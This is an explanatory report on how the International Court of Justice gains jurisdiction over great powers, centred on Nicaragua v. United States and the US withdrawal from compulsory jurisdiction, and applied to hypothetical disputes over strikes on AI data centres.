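# Great-power defiance of international courts, and what it means for disputes over strikes on AI facilities

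## How international courts gain authority over a state

International courts decide disputes between states, or try individuals, under international law. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) in The Hague is the United Nations' court for disputes between states and has sat since 1946. The UN General Assembly and Security Council elect its fifteen judges to nine-year terms, and no Council member has a veto in those elections. The court can rule on nearly any question of international law properly brought before it, including whether one state had the right to use force against another.

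Judgments of the International Court of Justice (ICJ) bind the states in the case, however powerful those states are, but the Court has no police to enforce them. The UN Security Council can act against a state that ignores a judgment, though any of its five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, the great powers discussed in this report) can veto that action. At the Court's eightieth anniversary in April 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the judges that respect for their decisions "is not optional" and counted states with special responsibility for world peace among those eroding international law (United Nations, *Remarks to Commemorate the 80th Anniversary of the International Court of Justice*, 2026). Quell (2026) pointed out in *World Court celebrates 80-year anniversary as the international legal framework is strained* that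 Russia was still attacking Ukraine that week in violation of an ICJ order.

A state that wanted to sue over a strike on an AI facility would also have to show that the defendant had agreed to face that particular court, before anyone argued about who had attacked what. A strike here is a physical attack or a destructive cyber operation, and an AI facility is a data centre or other site where companies or governments train or run advanced AI systems.

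### No case without consent

All 193 UN members are parties to the Statute of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the treaty that sets out the Court's powers. The Court may hear a case only if both states have also accepted its jurisdiction, meaning its authority to decide. Under Article 34 of the Statute, only states may be parties to a case, so a company whose data centre a foreign air force had destroyed would need a government to take up its claim.

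The broadest form of consent is the optional clause, Article 36(2) of the Statute. A state deposits a declaration with the UN Secretary-General to accept the Court's jurisdiction over legal disputes with any other state that has done the same. Lawyers call this compulsory jurisdiction, although a government may decline, limit or withdraw its acceptance. Canada's declaration, according to the text in the Dutch Treaty Database, excludes disputes over certain fisheries measures in the Northwest Atlantic and reserves the right to change its exclusions with effect from the moment it notifies the Secretary-General. A defendant may rely on the claimant's exclusions as well as its own.

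A United Nations budget document of April 2025 counted 74 declarations accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice (ICJ). *Iceland Recognizes ICJ's Compulsory Jurisdiction* (Karsu, 2026) reported that Iceland deposited another on 26 February 2026, bringing the total to 75. That is fewer than two in five UN members.

Among the great powers, only the United Kingdom has a declaration in force accepting the compulsory jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice. France ended its declaration in 1974, and the United States gave notice in 1985 that it was ending its own. Neither the Soviet Union nor Russia ever made one. The Republic of China made a declaration in 1946, but the government in Beijing disowned it in 1972, the year after it took over China's seat at the UN.

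British officials present the UK's acceptance of the International Court of Justice's jurisdiction under the optional clause as proof of loyalty to the Court, as the Foreign Office lawyer Sally Langrish did before the General Assembly in October 2025 (*The United Kingdom remains a steadfast supporter of the International Court of Justice*). But the acceptance has large exceptions, which cover disputes with present and former Commonwealth members, and disputes about nuclear weapons unless the other four great powers also consent and take part. A state relying on the optional clause alone can therefore sue only the UK among the five great powers, subject to those exceptions, and only if it has made its own declaration under the clause.

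A claimant against any of the other four usually looks for a compromissory clause, an article in a treaty that sends disputes about that treaty to a named court or tribunal. *The Practical Guide to Humanitarian Law* counts more than 300 treaties that send disputes to the ICJ in this way. *The International Court of Justice* (Bonini, 2026), a presentation by one of the Court's legal officers, reports that such clauses were the sole basis of jurisdiction in 38 per cent of cases between states from 1946 to 2024, more than any other basis. Article 22 of the convention against racial discrimination is typical. If two parties to the convention disagree about its interpretation or application, either can take the dispute to the ICJ if neither negotiation nor the convention's own procedures have settled it.

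This kind of consent covers only disputes about the treaty itself. To use Article 22 of the convention on racial discrimination, a state under bombardment has to argue that the bombing breached the convention, not that it was unlawful in itself. This is why so many cases about wars are brought in The Hague as cases about genocide or discrimination, and why the judges may decide a question that differs from the state's main complaint.

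A state can also join a treaty but exempt itself from the clause that gives the Court jurisdiction. It does this by making a reservation, a statement that a given article will not bind it, as the United States did when it joined the Genocide Convention. In 1999 Yugoslavia sued ten NATO states over their bombing campaign. Spain had made a similar reservation, and within weeks the Court removed the cases against Spain and the United States from its list because it manifestly lacked jurisdiction. In *Declaration of Judge Gaja*, Gaja (1999) approved of the removal, arguing that a claim whose basis plainly does not exist deserves no better treatment than a claim that offers no basis. The other eight cases lasted until 2004, when the Court found that it lacked jurisdiction over those too, and no judge ever ruled on whether the bombing was lawful.

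Two governments that want a ruling can negotiate a special agreement that puts a defined question to the Court. Burkina Faso and Niger asked the judges to determine their frontier from the astronomic marker of Tong-Tong to the beginning of the Botou bend, and gave the coordinates of both points to the second of arc. This method suits boundary disputes, but a state that has carried out an armed attack has little reason to sign such an agreement.

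Finally, a claimant can file first and hope that consent follows, which lawyers call *forum prorogatum*. The International Court of Justice's first case began this way. The United Kingdom sued Albania in 1947 over damage to its warships in the Corfu Channel, and the judges treated a letter from the Albanian government as acceptance of jurisdiction. Article 38(5) of the Court's *Rules of Court* (1978) now governs such applications. The Court forwards the application to the other state and takes no further action, including entering the case on its General List, unless that state consents. According to its handbook, the Court listed such applications before 1978 even when the claimant admitted that the other side refused jurisdiction. A government could therefore have a pending case against an unwilling opponent simply by filing.

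France, a great power, was the first state to agree under the new rule. On 11 April 2003 it accepted an application that the Republic of the Congo had filed four months earlier over criminal proceedings in France, according to an older edition of the International Court of Justice's handbook. France agreed again when Djibouti sued it, and lost on one point in 2008. In that case, *Separate Opinion of Judge Tomka* (2008) treated the consent as an agreement made by two unilateral acts, the application and the reply, which the judges then had to interpret to determine its scope.

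France's two acceptances concerned criminal investigations. Mali's attempt to use Article 38(5) in 2025 is closer to a dispute over a strike, because it accused Algeria of aggression for shooting down a Malian drone. The Centre for International Law's *International Courts and Tribunals Bulletin Issue 3* (2025) noted that the case will not proceed unless Algeria consents.

### Arbitral tribunals and the International Criminal Court

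An arbitral tribunal is normally set up for one dispute and disbands when its work is over. The parties, or a treaty they have joined, determine how to choose the arbitrators. The tribunal's decision is called an award, while a standing court such as the ICJ gives a judgment. Arbitration also requires states' consent, but some states gave it decades ago by joining a treaty with compulsory dispute settlement. The main example is the 1982 UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (UNCLOS). Despite its name, the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague is mostly an office that administers arbitrations decided by separate tribunals. It administered 251 arbitrations in 2025, including 53 new ones (Permanent Court of Arbitration, 2026).

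The International Criminal Court (ICC) tries individuals for genocide, war crimes and other grave crimes. It cannot declare a state responsible or order one to pay. China, Russia and the United States are not members, but the ICC can still try their citizens for crimes committed on a member's territory, which has made it a target. The court's president, Tomoko Akane, told the General Assembly that the United States had sanctioned 13 ICC judges and prosecutors before sanctioning the court itself in October 2026 (Anews' *International Criminal Court chief says US sanctions seek to obstruct course of justice* (2026)).

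### From application to reparation

A case at the ICJ usually begins with an application, in which the claimant names the defendant, states its claim and identifies, as far as possible, the legal ground for jurisdiction. The Registrar, the Court's chief administrator, sends a copy to the defendant and notifies every UN member. If the case concerns the interpretation of a treaty with other parties, those states may intervene to argue for their own reading, but the Court's reading will then bind them too. The United States has rejected compulsory jurisdiction for forty years but still uses the Court. It filed a declaration of intervention in South Africa's genocide case against Israel on 12 March 2026, according to the Centre for International Law's *ICT Bulletin Issue 5* (2026).

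When harm is near, a party can ask for provisional measures, which are binding interim orders meant to protect the parties' rights until final judgment. These requests take priority over all other cases. The judges ask whether the Court at least appears to have jurisdiction, and whether there is a real and imminent risk of irreparable harm to the rights in dispute. Their order can differ from the request and can bind the state that made it.

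The defendant may then raise preliminary objections, which are arguments that the Court may not hear the case. It must do so within three months after the claimant delivers its main written pleading, the Memorial. An objection suspends work on the rest of the case. The judges can uphold it, reject it, or postpone deciding it if they cannot separate it from the rest of the case. If the case continues, it moves to the merits stage, where the judges decide who is right after further written pleadings and a hearing. They decide by majority vote, and the presiding judge breaks a tie.

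A state that loses on the merits owes full reparation, but the Court seldom sets the amount in that judgment. It usually tells the parties to negotiate and decides the amount only if they fail to agree. In the Democratic Republic of the Congo's case against Uganda, it gave judgment on responsibility in 2005 and on reparations in 2022. The Court's caseload adds to the delay. Court President Yuji Iwasawa told the General Assembly in late 2026 that a record 24 cases between states were pending. He said that since August 2025 the judges had delivered one judgment, on a question of intervention, and two advisory opinions, which are non-binding answers to legal questions from UN bodies (SANA's *محكمة العدل الدولية*).

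None of these stages requires the defendant to take part. If it stays away, the claimant can ask for a decision in its favour under Article 53 of the Statute. The absent state does not lose automatically, because the judges must first satisfy themselves that they have jurisdiction and that the claim is well founded in fact and law.

### Why a ruling binds, and why leaving comes too late

Under Article 94(1) of the UN Charter, every member must obey the International Court of Justice's decisions in its own cases. Article 59 of the Court's Statute makes a judgment binding only on the parties and only in that case, so a judgment on one state's air strike would not bind another state that carried out an identical one. Article 60 rules out any appeal. A party can ask for revision if it discovers a decisive new fact, but only within ten years of the judgment.

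It was less clear whether the Court's interim orders, called provisional measures, bind states. Article 41 of the Statute gives the Court power to "indicate" measures that "ought to be taken", and governments long argued that this wording made the orders only advice. In 2001 the Court ruled that they are binding, in a case Germany had brought to stop the United States from executing a German citizen. The execution had gone ahead despite an interim order.

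Under Article 36(6), the Court itself decides whether it has jurisdiction, and once it finds that it does, a government's claim that it never consented carries no legal weight. Jurisdiction depends on whether consent existed on the day of filing. Liechtenstein sued Guatemala in December 1951, a few weeks before Guatemala's optional-clause declaration expired. Guatemala argued that the Court lost its authority over the case when the declaration expired. The judges rejected this argument in 1953, holding that an expiry after filing could not undo jurisdiction the Court already had.

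The same reasoning applies when a state ends its declaration or leaves a treaty in response to a lawsuit. Doing so protects it from later claims, but it remains a defendant in the pending case. The ICC applies a similar rule to its members, which Akane restated in 2026, a year in which she reported six notices of withdrawal. A state that expects a case has to act before the claimant files, so the right to change a declaration with immediate effect, which Canada has kept, is valuable.

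### Four kinds of defiance

A great power that raises preliminary objections is using the procedure as intended, even if it does so to avoid a ruling on what it did. Staying out of the optional clause from the start is not defiance either. Four kinds of conduct do count as defiance, and their legal standing differs a good deal.

A state can refuse to appear, either for the whole case or after losing on jurisdiction. Article 53 of the ICJ Statute provides for this, and most lawyers do not regard absence as a breach in itself. A state can also refuse to comply with a final judgment or an interim order, which breaches Article 94(1) of the UN Charter. It can block enforcement in the Security Council, though only the five permanent members can do so alone, using the veto the Charter gives them. Finally, it can respond to a case by withdrawing its consent to jurisdiction. Withdrawal is lawful if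 the state respects the terms of that consent, but it is not retroactive.

A great power can thus use three of the four without clearly breaching the Statute or the Charter, and a count of broken judgments would not include them. A state can also combine them, as the United States did when it used all four in its dispute with Nicaragua in the 1980s.

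## Nicaragua v. United States: a judgment against an absent defendant

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing revolutionary movement, took power in Nicaragua after the fall of President Anastasio Somoza. The United States gave the new government more than $100 million in economic aid by January 1981. It ended the aid that April, citing reports that Nicaragua was helping to arm guerrillas in El Salvador. That year the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) began to finance the contras, the armed opponents of the Sandinistas. The International Court of Justice's 1986 judgment on the merits, *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua*, cites press reports that the contra force grew from 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983.

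The CIA also ran operations of its own, using speedboats, a leased mother ship and hired men from other Latin American countries. On 10 October 1983 these men attacked the port of Corinto and destroyed five oil storage tanks. In early 1984 they mined the waters in or near three ports. Nicaragua counted twelve vessels damaged or destroyed, two people dead and fourteen wounded. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader, swore that a CIA official had told him to say on clandestine radio that the contras had laid the mines. In May 1984, seven weeks after the Senate heard that President Reagan had approved the mining plan himself, he told a television interviewer that Nicaraguan rebels had planted the mines.

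On 6 April 1984 Secretary of State George Shultz wrote to the UN Secretary-General that the US acceptance of the Court's jurisdiction "shall not apply to disputes with any Central American State". He wrote that the change would take effect immediately and last two years, and that it was meant to protect regional peace talks. Nicaragua filed its application three days later. On 10 May the Court refused an American request to strike the case from the list and issued provisional measures requiring the United States to stop restricting access to Nicaragua's ports, in particular by laying mines. The Court then considered whether it could hear the case.

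### The Shultz letter and the missing ratification

Nicaragua relied mainly on the optional clause, under which the United States had accepted compulsory jurisdiction in August 1946. That acceptance was to last five years and then continue until six months after the United States gave notice of termination. *Case Concerning Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1984), the International Court of Justice's judgment on jurisdiction of 26 November 1984, sets out both this commitment and the letter in which Shultz tried to avoid it. With six months' notice, his change could not have taken effect before October 1984, long after Nicaragua had filed its case.

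American lawyers argued from reciprocity. A state can invoke the optional clause only against a state that has accepted "the same obligation". Nicaragua's acceptance had no time limit or notice period, so the lawyers argued that Nicaragua could have withdrawn overnight and that the United States should be free to do the same against Nicaragua. The judges held that reciprocity applies to the scope and substance of what states have accepted, including their reservations, but not to the formal conditions for ending an acceptance. They also denied that Nicaragua could have withdrawn overnight, since withdrawing a declaration that has no time limit requires reasonable notice. The United States had freely chosen the six-month clause, and it owed that notice to every other state in the system.

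Nicaragua's own acceptance of jurisdiction was a harder problem. In September 1929 it had signed the protocol to the Statute of the Permanent Court of International Justice, the ICJ's predecessor, and declared that it accepted that court's jurisdiction unconditionally. The declaration could bind Nicaragua only after it ratified the protocol and deposited the ratification in Geneva. Both chambers of its legislature approved ratification in 1935. In November 1939 the foreign ministry telegraphed the League of Nations that the document would follow. The League's files contain no record that it arrived, and a League lawyer pointed this out in a 1942 letter. Nicaragua's representative told the judges that the records were scanty, and that if anyone had sent the document by sea, wartime attacks on shipping might explain its loss.

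The question mattered because Article 36(5) of the ICJ Statute transfers to the new Court old declarations that are "still in force". The United States argued that a declaration which had never bound Nicaragua could not still be in force in 1945. According to the International Court of Justice's summary of the 1984 judgment, the majority relied on the French text, which refers to declarations whose duration has not yet expired. The majority considered the 1929 declaration valid, with a potential effect that became real when Nicaragua ratified the UN Charter and with it the new Statute. The judges added that official publications had listed Nicaragua among the states that had accepted the Court's jurisdiction for nearly forty years, and that its constant acquiescence was itself a valid way of showing consent.

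That reading fits the English phrase poorly, and the argument from forty years of conduct is stronger. But that argument comes close to substituting silence for a formal act of consent, and the United States had objected that compulsory jurisdiction requires the clearest evidence of a state's intention. The judges upheld jurisdiction under the optional clause by eleven votes to five. Stephen Schwebel, the American judge, voted against. He thought Nicaragua had never accepted compulsory jurisdiction and that, even if it had, reciprocity allowed the United States to withdraw from it immediately in relation to Nicaragua.

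Nicaragua added a second basis for jurisdiction in its first full written pleading, the 1956 Treaty of Friendship, Commerce and Navigation between the two countries. Article XXIV sent disputes about the treaty to the ICJ if diplomacy did not settle them. The United States objected that Nicaragua's application had not claimed any breach of the treaty. The judges accepted the treaty as a basis by fourteen votes to two and held that Nicaragua did not first have to negotiate under it. But the treaty dealt with trade and shipping, so without the disputed 1929 declaration the judges could not have ruled generally on the use of force.

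The United States also argued that the case was inadmissible, meaning that the judges should decline it even if they had jurisdiction. It said that:

- Nicaragua's neighbours had interests at stake and were not before the Court;
- the UN Charter left threats to peace and claims of self-defence to the Security Council;
- a court could not establish facts or give workable orders in the middle of a war;
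- regional negotiations should run their course first.

These are serious objections to judging a continuing conflict. The Court replied that its judgment would bind only the two parties, that other states could apply to intervene or bring their own cases, and that the Council could address the same events politically while the Court addressed them legally. It also held that Nicaragua did not have to exhaust the regional talks before suing. The judges, including Schwebel, agreed unanimously that the case was admissible.

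### Judging without the defendant

On 18 January 1985 the agent representing the United States told the Court that the jurisdiction judgment was "clearly and manifestly erroneous as to both fact and law". The agent said that the United States would take no further part in the case and reserved its rights regarding any later decision. Later that year the United States gave notice to end both the 1956 treaty and its optional-clause declaration, too late to affect this case.

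The International Court of Justice regretted the United States' withdrawal more deeply than earlier absences because the country had argued two full stages of the case before leaving. By contesting jurisdiction, it had acknowledged the judges' power to decide that question, and a defendant cannot accept that power only if the ruling is in its favour. The United States remained a party to the case, and the judgment would bind it even in its absence.

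Nicaragua invoked Article 53 of the Statute, so the judges had to test its claim for themselves. They required the same degree of certainty about the law as in any other case. Judges are supposed to know the law without the parties' help, and the United States had already argued much of it in 1984. They required convincing evidence of the facts, so far as the nature of the case permitted, and admitted that their own enquiries could not fully make up for a missing party. They could have appointed investigators but thought this impractical, because the work might have had to cover several countries, including the United States.

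At the hearings in September 1985 Nicaragua called five witnesses: two members of its own government, an American law professor, a priest, and David MacMichael, a former CIA analyst. No one represented the United States to cross-examine them, so the judges questioned them at length. Nicaragua also filed Chamorro's sworn statement, and the judges asked it for further documents after the hearings.

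The judges weighed this material by a few rules. Press reports could corroborate a fact but not prove it, since many reports may go back to a single source. The judges did not count opinions as evidence, and they gave hearsay little weight. They treated ministers' statements with great caution, except where a statement went against the minister's own government. In October 1983, for example, a reporter asked Reagan about CIA involvement in an attack on an oil depot at Corinto, Nicaragua. Reagan declined to comment but defended covert action in general. The judges took this as an admission that the United States had something to do with the attack, though not that its personnel took part directly.

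Nicaragua also wanted the judges to treat the American plea of self-defence as an admission of everything alleged in its application. They refused because the United States had never listed the acts it was defending. They also dropped three of the ten incidents that Nicaragua had listed alongside the mining. They found no evidence that the CIA had planned or taken part in two of them, an air raid on Managua airport and an attack on a fuel store, and the third duplicated the mining claim. They disregarded a sabotage manual because only newspaper reports connected it with the CIA.

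The United States continued to argue its case outside the courtroom. In September 1985 the State Department published *Revolution Beyond Our Borders*, a defence of its policy, and an American office in The Hague sent copies to a Court official. The judges said they could use the publication within limits, because they wanted to know the United States' views but would not let it gain an advantage by staying away.

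Its absence considerably weakened the United States' case. It had earlier filed documents captured from Salvadoran guerrillas, which referred repeatedly to "Lagos", supposedly a code name for Nicaragua. Without American experts to explain the documents, the judges could not tell whether that was right. To protect its sources, the State Department had also withheld the intelligence reports behind one of its papers. A government that needs to protect its sources may see little to gain from appearing, but a court can't give much weight to evidence it hasn't seen.

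### From the UN Charter to customary law

Though absent, the United States still won an important point based on its 1946 declaration, which excluded disputes "arising under a multilateral treaty" unless every treaty party affected by the decision was also before the Court. The judges had postponed ruling on this objection in 1984 because they could not tell which states a decision would affect until they had examined the facts. El Salvador had tried to intervene that August, stating that Nicaragua was attacking it and that it had asked the United States for help. The judges denied it a hearing and rejected its request to intervene at that stage.

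In 1986 the judges held by eleven votes to four that they could not decide whether the United States had broken the UN Charter or the Charter of the Organization of American States. The United States claimed to be defending El Salvador, so any ruling on that claim would affect El Salvador. The judges applied the US reservation on multilateral treaties even though nobody was there to argue for it, because the United States had not waived it by withdrawing from the case.

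The judges then decided the case under customary international law, the rules that states follow in practice and accept as legally binding. The United States had argued that the Charter had absorbed the older customary rules on force. The judges held that a customary rule continues to exist even when a treaty contains an identical one. To show that states regarded the ban on force as law, they relied among other things on states' attitudes to General Assembly resolutions, especially a 1970 declaration on friendly relations. Both parties had also accepted that the Charter's principles on force essentially matched customary law.

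The reservation covered only disputes arising under treaties, so it kept out the Charter but not a rule of customary law with much the same content. An American reader might well feel cheated, but a government that wanted to exclude every dispute about the use of force could have written an exception for armed conflict, as a number of other states have done.

### The holdings

The International Court of Justice delivered its judgment on 27 June 1986. The official summary, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), lists sixteen decisions with each judge's vote. The table gives the main ones.

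| Decision | Vote | Judges against |
|---|---|---|
| The multilateral treaty reservation applies | 11–4 | Ruda, Elias, Sette-Camara, Ni |
| Collective self-defence does not justify the US actions | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| Training, arming and financing the contras was unlawful intervention | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| The attacks on ports and a naval base, and the forms of contra support that involved force, broke the ban on force | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
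| The mining broke customary rules on force, intervention, sovereignty and maritime commerce | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
| The mining broke the 1956 treaty | 14–1 | Schwebel |
| The United States should have warned shipping about the mines | 14–1 | Oda |
| A CIA manual encouraged the contras to break humanitarian law | 14–1 | Oda |
| The United States owes reparation for its breaches of customary law | 12–3 | Oda, Schwebel, Jennings |
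| The United States owes reparation for its breaches of the 1956 treaty | 14–1 | Schwebel |

The court held that arming and training the contras was a use of force against Nicaragua, while sending them money was unlawful intervention but not a use of force. Intervention means coercing another state over matters it has a right to decide for itself, such as its political system or foreign policy. The United States did not breach the customary rule against intervention by cutting off aid, reducing Nicaragua's sugar quota and imposing a trade embargo. The embargo did breach the 1956 treaty, which shows that a commercial treaty can prohibit conduct that general international law permits.

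Nicaragua had asked for at least $370.2 million. As usual, the judges left the amount for later.

### Who answers for the contras

Nicaragua said that the contras were mercenaries under American command and that the United States was therefore responsible for everything they did, including killing, torturing and kidnapping civilians. The evidence that the contras depended on the United States was considerable. The CIA had paid their leaders, supplied weapons, trained fighters and passed on intelligence about Nicaraguan troop movements. Chamorro described CIA officers giving what amounted to orders.

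The International Court of Justice held that even a "preponderant or decisive" American part in financing, organising, training and equipping the contras, choosing their targets and planning their operations did not make their crimes American acts. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had effective control of the particular operations in which the crimes took place. Contra fighters could have committed such acts without American control, and they went on fighting after Congress cut off military aid in 1984.

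The judges did attribute the port attacks and the mining to the United States, because the CIA had hired the men who carried them out and American agents had helped to plan, direct and support the operations. They did so even though they found no proof that American military personnel took a direct part.

Under the effective control test, a state that backs an armed group may not be responsible for the group's acts, but it is still responsible for its own. The CIA had given the largest contra group a manual on psychological warfare, which advised "neutralizing" selected judges and officials in front of assembled villagers. The judges held the United States responsible for encouraging unlawful acts by supplying the manual, but did not attribute any resulting killings to it. By the same logic, a government that armed a group which later sabotaged a data centre would be responsible for arming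 the group, but it would be responsible for the sabotage only if the claimant could prove that the government controlled that operation.

### Self-defence and the armed attack threshold

The United States' main defence on the merits was collective self-defence, the right to use force to help another state that is under attack. The judges rejected this defence on several grounds.

A state may use force in self-defence only against an armed attack. Armed attacks include regular troops crossing a border and a state sending armed bands abroad, if the bands' operation has the scale and effects of an armed attack by regular forces. Giving rebels weapons or logistical support is not an armed attack. So even if Nicaragua had armed the Salvadoran guerrillas, El Salvador's allies could not lawfully use force against Nicaragua in response.

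Collective self-defence also requires that the victim declare itself under attack and ask for help. The judges saw no evidence that El Salvador, Honduras or Costa Rica had behaved like victims of an attack when the American operations began. They also did not find those operations necessary, and considered some disproportionate to any aid the guerrillas might have received from Nicaragua.

Under the judgment, arming rebels is an unlawful use of force but not an armed attack. It does not entitle the target's allies to respond with force, because the judges recognised no right of collective armed response to anything less than an armed attack.

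### Schwebel's dissent

Judge Schwebel thought the majority had misjudged both the facts and the law, and he had good evidence on the facts. The intelligence committee of the US House of Representatives was sceptical enough about the contra programme to back a ban on it. Yet in May 1983 it reported "with certainty" that a major portion of the weapons going from Cuba and other communist countries to the Salvadoran rebels passed through Nicaragua with the Sandinistas' help. It added that the rebels relied on sites in Nicaragua for communications and command. Nicaragua's foreign minister had sworn that his government had never supplied arms to either side in El Salvador's civil war. But MacMichael, Nicaragua's own witness, conceded under questioning from the bench that he believed the government had been involved in supplying arms to the rebels in late 1980 and early 1981. Schwebel accused Nicaragua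 of giving the Court false testimony to conceal its support for the rebels.

On the law, he relied on the General Assembly's definition of aggression, which covers a state's "substantial involvement" in sending armed bands as well as the sending itself. He considered that providing weapons, training, command posts and sanctuary together amounted to such involvement, so Nicaragua had in effect attacked El Salvador and the United States could lawfully respond. He also argued that a state that had started the violence and then misled the judges about it should not obtain relief from them. But he voted with the majority against the United States on its failure to warn shipping and on the manual.

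The majority accepted part of his account. It inferred, partly from Nicaragua's own records, that aid had reached the Salvadoran rebels from Nicaraguan territory until early 1981. But it considered the later evidence very weak. The United States had aircraft, ships and other surveillance in the region, yet neither it nor El Salvador had traced and intercepted a continuing flow. The majority reasoned that either the traffic was smaller than Washington claimed, or it went on without the knowledge of governments that wanted to stop it, in which case Nicaragua could also say it had not known. The majority did not find it proved that the Nicaraguan government was responsible for arms shipments in either period.

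This is open to criticism, since the House committee had seen intelligence that the judges had not. But the United States could have contested the point in The Hague, and better evidence of arms shipments alone would not have changed the outcome under the majority's definition of an armed attack. The British judge, Sir Robert Jennings, agreed with the majority that supplying arms could not by itself amount to an armed attack, but thought it might when combined with other involvement. He also considered it dangerous to define self-defence narrowly while the UN's system for protecting states did not work.

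A lower threshold carries the opposite danger, because it would allow outside powers to use force in many more civil wars. It would also have been awkward for the United States, which had supplied the contras with weapons, training and intelligence. That support was better documented than anything Nicaragua had done in El Salvador. Under Schwebel's reading of the law, it could itself count as an armed attack on Nicaragua unless the United States could prove it was defending El Salvador.

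## Withdrawing consent to avoid the next case

On 7 October 1985, less than three weeks after Nicaragua's lawyers finished arguing the merits at the International Court of Justice, Secretary of State George Shultz notified the UN Secretary-General that the United States was ending its optional-clause declaration. The declaration required six months' notice, so it expired on 7 April 1986, as D'Amato (1986) noted in *The United States Should Accept, by a New Declaration, the General Compulsory Jurisdiction of the World Court*. The Court issued its merits judgment on 27 June 1986.

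The United States gave notice of withdrawal after it lost on jurisdiction but before it knew how the judges would rule on the contras. Until the withdrawal took effect in April 1986, any other state with a declaration in force could still have sued it under the optional clause, subject to both sides' reservations, but none did. Many accounts simply say that the United States withdrew in 1986, which makes the withdrawal look like a response to losing the case. Even the American Bar Association's *Reports to the House of Delegates* (1995) gives that year, though it correctly attributes the withdrawal to the Court's decision to accept jurisdiction.

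### How a state ends its consent

The Statute of the ICJ lets states accept compulsory jurisdiction "at any time" but has no article on withdrawing, so each state sets the terms of withdrawal in its own declaration. Some declarations set a notice period, and others allow the state to leave or add exceptions as soon as it notifies the Secretary-General. If a declaration has no withdrawal terms, the Court requires reasonable notice, as it told the United States in 1984.

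The United States chose its six-month notice period deliberately. A Senate committee wrote in 1946 that the period amounted to giving up any intention of withdrawing when threatened with a lawsuit. Ende (1986), in *Reaccepting the Compulsory Jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice*, contrasted this with Britain's practice, which let the government cancel a declaration and soon deposit a new one with more exceptions. He thought the United States would now accept nothing less than a right to change its terms immediately, although such a right encourages claimants to file too early.

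Leaving a treaty is usually slower. The 1956 commercial treaty with Nicaragua required one year's notice, which the United States gave in May 1985. If a treaty has no withdrawal clause, the general law of treaties allows withdrawal only if the parties intended to permit it or the nature of the treaty implies a right to withdraw, and the withdrawing state must normally give twelve months' notice.

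Consent must be in force on the day a case is filed, so a state can defeat a claim about a past act by withdrawing its consent before the victim files. If a state bombed a data centre in March and its consent lapsed in June, a victim that filed in July could not rely on that consent.

### Sofaer's reasons and the replies

Abraham Sofaer, the State Department's legal adviser and a former federal judge, called the American acceptance of compulsory jurisdiction an experiment that had not worked. He told reporters that when President Truman signed the declaration in 1946, more than half of UN members had accepted compulsory jurisdiction and there was reason to hope nearly all would. Most countries that joined the UN later did not accept it. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Rejects 'Compulsory' World Court Jurisdiction* (1985) reported that 45 acceptances remained after the American withdrawal. The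 State Department said the United States had never managed to use its acceptance to bring another state before the Court, while other states had sued it three times.

The numbers were right, but they support his argument less than he suggested. A state that had not accepted compulsory jurisdiction could not use the optional clause to sue the United States either. The United States had also weakened its own power to sue. Its declaration excluded matters within its domestic jurisdiction "as determined by the United States of America", a condition known as the Connally reservation. Because reservations apply reciprocally, any state that the United States sued could declare the dispute a domestic matter and avoid the court's jurisdiction.

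Bulgaria's forces shot down an airliner that had strayed over its territory in 1955. The United States sued, Bulgaria invoked the American reservation, and the United States later dropped the case. D'Amato wrote that the United States had considered suing other states several times but held back for fear that they would do the same. He also cited the law professor Thomas Franck's view that the reservation had put other countries off joining, because it suggested that the Americans did not take the Court seriously. The United States could have solved this by deleting the reservation. It never invoked the reservation against Nicaragua, and Ende thought it could not have claimed in good faith that mining another country's harbours was a domestic matter.

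The second complaint was that the Court's judges were hostile to American interests, which Ende considered perhaps the administration's main reason for leaving. The voting gives this some support. All five judges who rejected jurisdiction under the optional clause in 1984 came from the United States or its allies Britain, Italy, Japan and West Germany. But the French judge voted with the majority, and in 1986 the French, Italian and Norwegian judges all rejected the American plea of self-defence. Sofaer himself told the Senate that the weaknesses he saw in the Court's composition were not new. Ende proposed letting either side insist on a chamber, a smaller panel of judges whose membership the parties could influence. The United States and Canada had already used one to settle their maritime boundary in the Gulf of Maine.

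Sofaer's most serious objection was to judges ruling on the use of force at all. Ende summarised the American position as a fear that binding rulings on aggression, self-defence and intervention, where the law was so disputed, would intrude on national sovereignty and security. A government can hold that view in good faith. But the United States could have excluded such disputes and kept the rest of its acceptance, as eight states, including El Salvador and Israel, did at the time. Zagaris (1985) reports in *ABA Committee on International Courts Reports on Compulsory Jurisdiction* that a committee chaired by D'Amato told the government a redrafted acceptance could meet its objections.

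The lawyers disagreed about what the new text should contain. Ende wanted to exclude armed conflict entirely. D'Amato proposed that in cases about continuing hostilities the Court should declare the parties' rights and duties but issue no order. He argued that an order to stop fighting could force the Security Council to choose between enforcing a judgment and keeping the peace, if enforcement risked widening the war. Under his proposal, Nicaragua could have obtained a ruling that the mining was unlawful, but not an order to end it. The American Bar Association, which called in August 1994 for a new declaration, wanted no exception for force. It pointed out that if a declaration excluded acts of self-defence, the judges would have to examine the fighting to decide whether the exclusion applied, which is the inquiry the exclusion is meant to prevent.

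Sofaer had answered the drafting proposals in a December 1985 letter to D'Amato, writing that "clever drafting" could not guarantee that the Court would respect the limits a state set. D'Amato conceded that the judges had read their jurisdiction generously but saw no evidence that they had ignored the clear meaning of words. If they ever did, he argued, the United States could withdraw on six months' notice.

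A few scholars thought the United States had not gone far enough. Scott and Carr, in *The ICJ and Compulsory Jurisdiction* (1987), argued for abolishing the optional clause. Michael Glennon, the American law professor who had testified for Nicaragua, considered in *Constitutional Issues in Terminating U.S. Acceptance of Compulsory Jurisdiction* (1987) whether the president could end the declaration without the Senate, which had approved it in 1946. He concluded that a challenge in the American courts would probably fail.

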